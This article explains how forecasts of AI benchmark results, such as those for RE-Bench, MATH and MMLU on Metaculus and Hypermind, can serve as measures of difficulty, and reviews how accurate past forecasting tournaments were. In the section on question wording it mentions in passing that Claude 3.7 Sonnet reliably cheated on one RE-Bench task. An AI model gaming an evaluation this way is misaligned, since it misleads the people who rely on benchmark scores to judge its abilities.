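# Forecasts of AI benchmark results as measures of difficulty, and how AI labs cite them

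## How a forecast becomes an estimate of difficulty

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters give probabilities for when an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark, or for how high the best score will be on a certain day. They do this on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, in prediction markets such as Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket, and on expert panels.

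Forecasts of AI benchmark results can also serve as outside estimates of how hard the benchmarks are. If forecasters expect AI to need ten years for one test and one year for another, they presumably think the first is harder. AI labs and their staff have cited forecasts too, since a result looks more impressive if it was predicted to be years away. A forecast's reliability as a measure of difficulty depends on how it was made and on what other factors affected the predicted date.

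### Why the score alone is not enough

A benchmark score shows how hard a test is for current models, but not how long it will stay hard. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.2% on the three editions of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The third edition is plainly the hardest for that model, but the remaining 70% could take years, or the next model could get most of it. Scores on the second edition rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, scored 31.1% on it, and its successor scored 77.1% three months later, according to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

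The scoring scale is another problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench, the main example here. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making code for graphics chips run faster. A score of 0 matches the code that everyone starts from, and 1 matches a solution by human experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the average theoretical maximum at about 1.82, so a system that scores 1.0 has matched the experts' solution but can still improve a lot.

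The scoring rule also affects how hard a test looks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* takes METR's logs and counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.35 under that rule, while Google DeepMind reports 1.04 for it on the normal scale. The runs also differ, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the 0.35 would think RE-Bench much harder than a reader who saw only the 1.04.

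One remedy is to measure tasks by how long they take skilled people, as METR does with its "time horizons". Another is to forecast when AI will reach a given score on the test.

### From a question to a published number

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and its administrators follow them even when the background text on the same page contradicts them. If the facts remain too unclear to determine the outcome, the administrators resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or it rested on an assumption that no longer holds, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case. Questions about benchmarks are prone to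 these problems because maintainers revise the benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that a single update to OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed most of its tasks.

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. For a date or a number, they draw a curve showing how likely they think each value is. On many questions they can also assign some probability to values beyond the end of the range. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent ones.

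The site gives an example of how the median behaves in a small group. Alex enters 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although neither Alex nor Cedar predicted that.

Taking the median of a set of forecasts limits the effect of any one extreme answer. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a complaint that this counts someone who is guessing as much as an expert, because nobody can stake more on what they know well. Prediction markets let people do that. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. In May 2026, Manifold's market *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D* gave an 84% chance of a RE-Bench score above 1.27 before 2027. A trader who thinks the real chance is 90% expects to gain 6 cents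 on every contract that costs 84 cents and pays a dollar (or the equivalent in Manifold's play money), and can buy as many as their funds and the other traders allow.

In the Delphi technique, an expert-panel method that RAND developed for forecasting, organisers pick the experts, collect their answers, send the group a summary and then ask again. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used it in *Forecasting AI Progress* to draw up a research agenda. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and 12 finished the second round. Other panels include superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

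The three methods reward different things. A market pays traders for being right when the price is wrong, so it rewards private knowledge and gives people little reason to trade when the price already looks fair. Metaculus uses a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by giving their honest probability. It averages the score over the life of the question, which favours answering early and keeping the answer up to date. Its contests can use different rules, as in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, where a snapshot of everyone's forecasts on 17 January decides the ranking and the split of $10,000, so later updates earn no prize money. The Delphi procedure itself does not reward accuracy, so a panel relies on the choice of experts and their concern for their reputations.

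### A date or a score

Forecasters answer two kinds of questions about benchmarks. The first is when an AI will reach a given score, called the threshold, such as 1.5 on RE-Bench. The second is what the best score will be on a given date, such as 31 December 2025.

Forecasts of the best score by a given date can be checked against forecasts of when a given score will be reached. A record can only rise, so "the best score on 31 December is at least 1.5" and "an AI has reached 1.5 by 31 December" are the same event and should have the same probability. In February 2025, ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2025). Their combined forecast had a median of 1.447 and an upper quartile of 1.651, so they gave 1.5 by the end of 2025 a chance of somewhat under a half. A few months later, thirteen people on the same site answered the "when"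 question and gave only a 25% chance of an AI reaching 1.5 before September 2026. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, and the people may have been different, but both questions were about the same benchmark.

Anywhere else on the calendar, the conversion needs an assumption about how scores grow. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a set of predictions about automated programming, made theirs explicit. They assumed that the record follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts slowly, steepens, and flattens out as it nears a ceiling:

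score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and m is the date at which the score is half of L. Nobody knows L for RE-Bench, so Lifland and Jurkovic drew it from a bell curve centred on 2.0. They found that changing L by 0.25 moved the date at which the score reaches 1.5 by about half a year.

The same exercise works with two later data points, Epoch AI's best scores of 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 at the end of 2025. Each line below shows when a curve through both points crosses 1.5. The ceiling of 1.82 is Epoch AI's figure for the theoretical maximum, and 1.67 is Lifland and Jurkovic's average of the estimates from the benchmark's original paper.

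| Assumed growth | Date at which the score reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | mid-September 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 2.0 | early October 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1.82 | late November 2026 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1.67 | mid-February 2027 |

The first and last rows differ by five months, although they use identical data. The gap grows as the threshold gets closer to the ceiling. This is a problem because the thresholds people care about most tend to be close to saturation, where top scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between systems.

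### Measuring a forecast against the result

The median forecast is the value that the forecaster or group thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. An interval around it shows how unsure they are, such as the range between the quartiles, which contains half the probability, or an 80% interval. The median need not be in the middle of the interval. For one step in their model, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a median of 3 months and an 80% interval of half a month to 18 months. The median is closer to the low end because the curve they used has a long tail toward longer times.

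The lead is the expected date minus the actual date. If the median forecast is 31 March 2027 and a system reaches the score on 30 September 2026, the lead is plus six months, meaning AI reached the score earlier than expected. If a system first reaches it on 30 September 2027, the lead is minus six months.

Leads are easy to understand but hard to compare, because they grow with how far ahead the forecast was made. An alternative is to compare the actual pace of progress with the forecast pace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this for AI 2027, its own scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the same error in pace makes a milestone expected in one year about six and a half months late and one expected in four years nearly 26 months late.

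Neither figure accounts for how confident the forecaster was, so it helps to check where the outcome fell within the forecast distribution. The ten forecasters of February 2025 had a lower quartile of 1.199, meaning they gave a 25% chance to a result below that. Epoch AI gives the result as 1.13. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2024) reports a combined estimate of 0.933 from sixteen other people for the same quantity, which the result exceeded. With groups this small, whether AI "beat the forecast" can depend on which group's forecast is used.

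The Brier score is one of two standard scores for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The community prediction on Metaculus averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, about the same as putting 67% on the correct answer every time.

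The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Higher is better here, and zero is perfect. The log score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives −4.6 for a wrong forecast at 99% and −6.9 at 99.9%. For dates and numbers, the site takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. If a benchmark score is reached in 2027, a forecaster who spread their probability evenly over four years including 2027 has a height there of 0.25 per year and gets −1.39. A forecaster who put half of their probability evenly across 2027 gets −0.69.

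Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. In an example from Metaculus, which uses a rescaled log score, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to gain 28 points by entering 80% and to lose 34 by entering 99%. Over many questions, these scores also reflect calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Metaculus warns that a score on a single question means little, and most claims about one benchmark rest on a single question.

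### RE-Bench at 1.5

The "when" question mentioned above is Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025). It opened on 11 June 2025 and allows any time budget between 8 and 32 hours per task. In the human trials, the median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic treat 1.5 as saturation and estimate that it beats about 95% of human attempts. The best AI they knew of in April 2025 scored roughly 0.6.

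By August 2025, thirteen people had forecast when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench. Their median date was 31 March 2027, with quartiles of 4 September 2026 and 22 October 2027, and they put a 0.9% probability on dates after 2029. As an estimate of difficulty, the forecast implies that AI would reach this score about 21 months after the question opened, with even odds of doing so in the roughly thirteen and a half months between the quartiles.

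Others had roughly the same view of the benchmark. METR (2025) reports that, in a panel of experts and superforecasters on how fast AI might accelerate, both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, since many already expected it to be saturated by 2027. Jurkovic was bolder, with an 80% interval that ended in November 2026, while Lifland's ran to January 2031.

In November 2025, the Metaculus question had 50 forecasters and a median of 30 July 2027, four months later than before, and the gap between the quartiles had widened to nearly 23 months. More people had answered and the group as a whole was less sure, but RE-Bench had not become harder over the autumn.

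As of December 2026, the lower-quartile dates of both versions have passed and both median dates are still ahead. The RE-Bench score of 1.27 that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 is below the threshold of 1.5. There is good reason to think that a newer model would do better, since Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on the second ARC-AGI test in July, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had 77.1%. But somebody has to run RE-Bench on a newer model and publish the result. Google DeepMind runs it for its own purposes, to judge whether a model is nearing a level of research ability that would call for extra safeguards (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The end-2025 figure of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had tested them. An AI capable of scoring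 1.5 could therefore exist for months before the question resolves.

### What goes into the date

A crude formula shows why a forecast date is hard to read as difficulty alone:

waiting time = (ability needed − ability today) / pace of progress + delay before a result counts

The date a forecaster gives for AI passing a benchmark depends on both how hard they think the benchmark is and how fast they expect AI to improve. If a test is 12 units of ability away and AI gains 6 units a year, the wait is two years. The wait is the same if the test is 6 units away and AI gains 3 units a year. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published median whether forecasters thought the benchmark was hard and AI progress fast, or the benchmark easy and progress slow.

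The assumed pace can change quickly. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was 23 June 2028. By July it was 3 September 2027, nearly ten months earlier. The task was the same in both months, so the earlier date doesn't mean that it had become easier.

Pace also depends on how much the labs care about the particular test. In the responses to a 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected high RE-Bench scores tended to think that labs would optimise heavily for tasks of that kind. Many expected labs to withhold good results on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, for fear of scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this is part of why their forecasts were too low. Expecting labs to withhold results lowers a forecast just as expecting the tasks to be hard does.

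Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that framing can shift expert estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. General AI is a far vaguer target than a benchmark score, so the effect should be smaller here, but wording still matters. The criteria in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* allow a system to make many attempts and keep the best one, because the human participants could see their scores too, but they rule out spending more on computing than a human would cost in wages. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Each of these choices makes 1.5 easier or harder to reach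 without changing the remaining tasks. The Manifold market about the best human expert requires a score above 1.27, so Google DeepMind's 1.27 narrowly misses.

Comparing forecasts for two benchmarks removes part of the problem. When the same people forecast both on the same day, they apply the same view of the general pace of AI to each. If they expect one benchmark to be solved two years after the other, that gap depends less on their view of the pace than either date does. The gap still reflects their guesses about which benchmark the labs will work on and which results the labs will publish.

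## The Metaculus AI tournaments of 2018 to 2023

From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI. It was one of the first systematic attempts to forecast AI benchmarks. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk about the tournament by Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus. The organisers used structured interviews to collect 100 questions that they expected policymakers to find useful. Forecasters and researchers entered about 2,700 predictions, or about 27 per question. *The AI Fermi Prize* (jacobklagerros, 2019) announced Metaculus prizes of $400 and $200 every two weeks for good comments, such as explained forecasts and new models.

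Many questions were still open. The average Brier score on the resolved questions was 0.146, about what someone would get by giving the correct answer a 62% probability every time.

Later reviews of AI questions on Metaculus found worse Brier scores than the 0.146 from 2019. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (2023) put the average at 0.230, against a baseline of 0.25, and called the performance close to random. Metaculus replied that the figure for all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI was 0.207. It also ran a simulation in which the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on an event with a true probability of 50%, so a mediocre Brier score may only reflect uncertain questions. The better score from 2019 may also be partly due to easier questions.

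### Open Philanthropy's 111 questions

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Hypermind, another forecasting platform, ran the same questions in parallel. The Metaculus version opened in December 2020 as a tournament with $50,000 in prizes. *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* announced prizes for accuracy over six months, one year and two years.

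Some questions would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes. Forecasters had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but Metaculus did not count the answers towards the ranking. The prizes therefore gave forecasters a reason to answer these questions, but not to answer them carefully.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the results. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. They fell into four categories:

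- records on machine-learning benchmarks
- computing, such as the power of the top supercomputers or graphics chips' performance per dollar
- the number of papers published in a field
- economic indicators, such as the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company

Prieto used the "Metaculus prediction" as it stood when each question closed. Unlike the community prediction, it gives more weight to forecasters with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

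### Testing for bias

All 69 questions had numerical answers, so each forecast was a probability distribution. Prieto's test for bias starts by finding the share of that distribution that lay below the true value. For example, one question asked for the best score on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, on 14 June 2021. The median forecast was 57.36 and the upper quartile was 57.61. The result was 58.70, higher than 97% of the forecast distribution.

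If the curves are right, the true value has a 10% chance of landing in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a 10% chance of landing in the next tenth, and so on. Over many questions, the positions should therefore be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In symbols, if a quantity X really follows the forecast distribution F, then

P(F(X) ≤ u) = u, for every u between 0 and 1.

Too many positions near 100% mean that results tended to beat the forecasts, and too many near 0% mean the opposite. Too many at both ends mean that the curves were too narrow. For measures where a lower number is better, such as perplexity (how badly a language model predicts the next word), Prieto reversed the scale so that a high position always meant faster progress than expected.

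Prieto then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the 69 positions were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap, at any point on the scale, between the share of positions below that point and the share expected under an even spread. The gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so there was no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole.

However, pooling the categories can hide errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on computing and publication counts. Their forecasts for the economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

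| Category | Questions | Results above the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 20 |
| Publications | 17 | 2 |
| Computing | 10 | 2 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 |

Of the 32 benchmark results, 20 beat the median forecast, which is not remarkably more than the 16 or so expected from unbiased forecasts. But about half of the results landed in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, where only a quarter should have, so the forecasts were too low. They were also too narrow, since only about a third of the results fell between the quartiles, where half should have.

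On the COCO question, for example, forecasters expected the record to barely change. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat it by a margin that was ordinary for the benchmark's history. The median forecast was off by only 1.3 points, but the forecast distribution was so narrow that the result still fell near its edge. Prieto suspects that on several other questions, too, forecasters drifted towards expecting no new record as weeks passed without one. The medians were often close as estimates of difficulty, but forecasters were far too certain of them.

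### How strong the evidence is

To check the difference between categories, Prieto compared the 95% confidence intervals for their average positions. The interval for benchmark results did not overlap with those for computing or publications, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. Prieto also ran a regression, in which each of the other three categories had lower positions than benchmarks, with every p-value below 0.01.

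Those p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the questions were not independent. The 32 benchmark questions covered 13 benchmarks and indices, nearly all of them at two or three dates. On One Billion Word, a test of language modelling, the same record of 20.25 settled the January 2022 and February 2023 questions and beat the median both times. In a reply to comments, Prieto was 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, a more modest claim than the p-values suggest.

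The computing result is weaker still. In January 2022 the best graphics chip delivered 23.2 points of performance per dollar on a standard test, while the median forecast was 68.8. Prieto blames a temporary rise in chip prices, caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several supercomputer questions also had little to do with AI, since those machines mostly run numerical simulations. These categories therefore don't show that forecasters were too optimistic about AI in general.

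Some benchmark forecasts were also too high. WikiSQL tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries. Forecasters expected its record to be 91.6 in February 2023, but it had stayed at 87.8 since June 2021. A flat record does not show that a benchmark is hard. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found cases in which scores had not risen, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them.

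Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked Prieto how likely the benchmark bias was to persist. Prieto thought forecasters had probably already become more bullish in response. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close to the results.

### Accuracy, crowd size and horizon

The mean log score on the 69 questions was 0.701. Metaculus sets zero at the score of a flat forecast, which spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range, so its scale differs from the plain logarithm described earlier. Prieto explains that the score, which uses base-2 logarithms, measures the bits of information gained over the flat forecast. A score of 0.701 means the typical forecast put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the true value as a flat one would (2^0.701 ≈ 1.6). The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times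 the flat forecast's density.

About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat forecast, which Prieto summed up as narrowly beating chance. Mühlbacher objected that even perfect forecasts often lose this comparison. For the sum of two dice, for example, a flat forecast gives each of the 11 possible totals a probability of 1/11. The correct forecast gives a higher probability only to the totals from 5 to 9, so it beats the flat forecast only when one of those totals comes up, on 67% of rolls. Mühlbacher also thought the comparison with 2.17 unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

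Forecasts did not score better on questions with more forecasters or more predictions. Each question had roughly 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto's explanation is that even 25 are enough to get most of the benefit of combining forecasts.

Accuracy also did not fall noticeably as the time between closing and resolution grew, but the data could not rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the change in log score ran from −0.002 to +0.002 per day, which is up to 0.73 in either direction over a year. An extra year could therefore have eliminated the whole average advantage over a flat forecast without the analysis detecting it. The resolved questions also had gaps of about two years at most, so they cannot be used to judge the accuracy of forecasts five or six years ahead.

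Prieto also looked at 34 resolved questions from an earlier series, which Metaculus ran on a separate AI site in late 2019 and early 2020. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered them. On the 11 questions that asked for a number or date, their mean log score was 1.766, much better than the tournament's, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias. Prieto had too few questions to test benchmarks separately.

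### Why early results make AI look fast

A question about when AI will reach a threshold resolves as soon as AI reaches it, but stays open if progress is slow. Looking only at resolved questions therefore overstates how often progress is fast.

Suppose forecasters consider 100 benchmarks, each with its own threshold. For every one, they think AI is equally likely to reach the threshold in any of the ten years from 2021 to 2030, so the median date is the end of 2025. Suppose also that they are exactly right, and AI reaches ten thresholds a year, spread evenly over the year. Someone who checks the forecasts along the way will find this:

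| Checked at the end of | Questions resolved | Resolved before the median date | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 20 | 4 years |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 years |
| 2028 | 80 | 50 | 1 year |
| 2030 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

On every question resolved by the end of 2022, the forecasters appear far too pessimistic, by four years on average. Their forecasts are sound, and the apparent error disappears once all the questions have resolved.

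Lehmann (2025) showed in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that yes-or-no questions have the same problem if they can resolve before their deadline. "Will AI reach this score by 2030?" can resolve as yes in 2026, but usually can't resolve as no until the deadline. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. In every check made before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low.

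The effect also appears in the 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions, on all subjects, that Lehmann collected from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion should be much larger for AI milestones, where many questions run for years and few have resolved.

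In 2021, Dillon looked at 41 date questions about AI on Metaculus. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast and five earlier than even the lower quartile. Taken alone, these seven suggest that AI was progressing much faster than forecasters had expected.

Dillon then included the unresolved questions, for a total of 41. Forecasters had given 11 of these at least a 25% chance of resolving by that time. If the forecasts were right, about six to eight of the 11 should have resolved, but only four had. Three of the other 30 had resolved, which is hard to interpret because we know only that each had less than a 25% chance. If anything, the full set suggests that progress was slower than expected, while the resolved questions alone had suggested the opposite. However, the numbers are small, and comments on one unresolved question indicated that it should already have resolved.

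Questions about the best score on a fixed date don't have this bias, because they resolve on that date whether progress was fast or slow. All 69 questions in Prieto's analysis had a fixed date or period, so early resolution cannot explain why forecasters underestimated benchmark progress.

Yes-or-no questions avoid selection bias if the analysis includes only those whose deadlines have passed. Questions that resolve early must therefore be left out until their deadlines. The yes-or-no questions in Dillon's sample had short horizons, with a median of 77 days. Forecasters expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen in time, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would have been 2.5%, but Dillon considered this weak evidence of over-optimism because a general slowdown in AI would affect many questions at once.

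Date questions are also usable if forecasters gave a full probability curve. The curve gives the probability they assigned to AI reaching the threshold by today, and an analyst can compare that with what has happened on every question, including those still open. Lehmann considers collecting such curves the best solution because analysts then don't have to wait for the last deadline or discard early results.

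## MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast AI benchmark results. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be 12.7% at the end of June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They were forecasting scores for fixed dates, so the bias from early resolution can't explain the error.

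Some forecasters did much better the following year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance in 2022.

### The two benchmarks

MATH takes its questions from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The answers are free-form, so a model can't score by picking from a list. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that computer-science students who tried the benchmark scored between 40% and 90%. When MATH was released in January 2021, the best model got about 7%. The MATH paper reports that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concludes that substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models.

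MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Guessing gives about 25%, and most models did little better when the test came out in September 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. The MMLU paper puts expert level at 89.8%, the 95th percentile of human test takers in each subject.

Steinhardt's research group had helped create both tests. When it released MATH, at least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for models. Steinhardt had worried about that too.

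### The first year on Hypermind

The contest ran on Hypermind and covered four benchmarks. Besides MATH and MMLU, these were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise actions in videos, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the model. For each benchmark, forecasters drew probability curves for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

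Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years. The 60 to 70 participants received an average of about $20 each per question. Anyone could enter, although Planned Obsolescence calls the participants superforecasters. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote the RE-Bench forecasts described above, has said that he isn't a superforecaster in the strict sense.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
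|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH record was 6.9%, so forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points. The actual gain was 43. On MMLU, the expected and actual gains depend on the starting score. Planned Obsolescence uses GPT-3's 44%, which makes the expected gain 13 points and the actual gain more than 23. Lifland listed the record at the time as 49.8%, which makes the expected gain 7 points and the actual gain 18.

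The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had considered even a score of 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The two vision results were towards the edges of their distributions but inside the intervals. If four 90% intervals are well calibrated and the questions are independent, the chance that two or more results fall outside them is about 5%. The real chance was probably somewhat higher, because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models.

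The size of the MATH error also depended heavily on when Google published Minerva. The model, which scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 figure three years early. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the highest score before 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, half a year before the date for which Hypermind's forecasters had expected 52%.

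### Money, software and skill

One possible explanation is that $20 per question was too little to encourage much thought. Another is that Hypermind's software limited how wide a curve forecasters could draw, which made some forecasts look more certain than the forecasters were.

The software's limit on the width of forecasts may explain part of the MMLU error. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result without the limit. On MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile without the limit.

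A separate forecast makes both excuses less convincing for MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, using software with no such limit. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. That score would presumably have been much further into the tail of any forecast they made for 2022.

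Machine-learning researchers probably wouldn't have predicted progress better than the forecasters in 2021. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. Lifland was also more pessimistic than the crowd. But hardly any researchers had written down their predictions, so the evidence for this is mostly Steinhardt's impression.

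### The second year

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour on them in July 2022, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

For MATH, they began with the past rate of progress. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it from 50.3% to 85.1% in a year. On other benchmarks, however, scores had often jumped early and then slowed down. Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace:

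50.3 + 0.6 × 2.9 × 12 ≈ 71

The group also approached the question by listing improvements that someone could make to Minerva, such as better prompts, more training data or a calculator, and estimating how many points each would add. They put a 12% chance on no significant progress.

On MMLU, Minerva scored about 20 points higher than the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, in science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would therefore gain 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following year was lower, at 72.5%.

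| Benchmark | Record in July 2022 | Hypermind median | Metaculus median | Result in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 64.1% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 72.5% | 83% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's forecasts were close to those on Metaculus. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where their median was about as far below the result as the Metaculus median was above it. But the MMLU result was far outside the range they considered likely, for the second year running.

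The reasoning behind Steinhardt's MATH forecast was also partly right. The new record came from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4. He later attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and 8 to fine-tuning on worked solutions. He had expected both kinds of gain but had forgotten that a new model would also learn from more data.

This round provides evidence from only one researcher and two questions for the common claim that machine-learning researchers have learned to forecast. A survey from the same summer suggests otherwise. In mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected it to take years for AI to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. People who can extrapolate a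 benchmark score may still be poor at predicting what the models will be able to do.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides further evidence on experts and superforecasters. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage process in which people forecast alone, discussed their differences in teams and wrote up their reasons. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

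The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were very low. They put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, at about the time Minerva reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Even the revised forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

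| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. Their average was 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters, but it was still too low. The four results were not independent.

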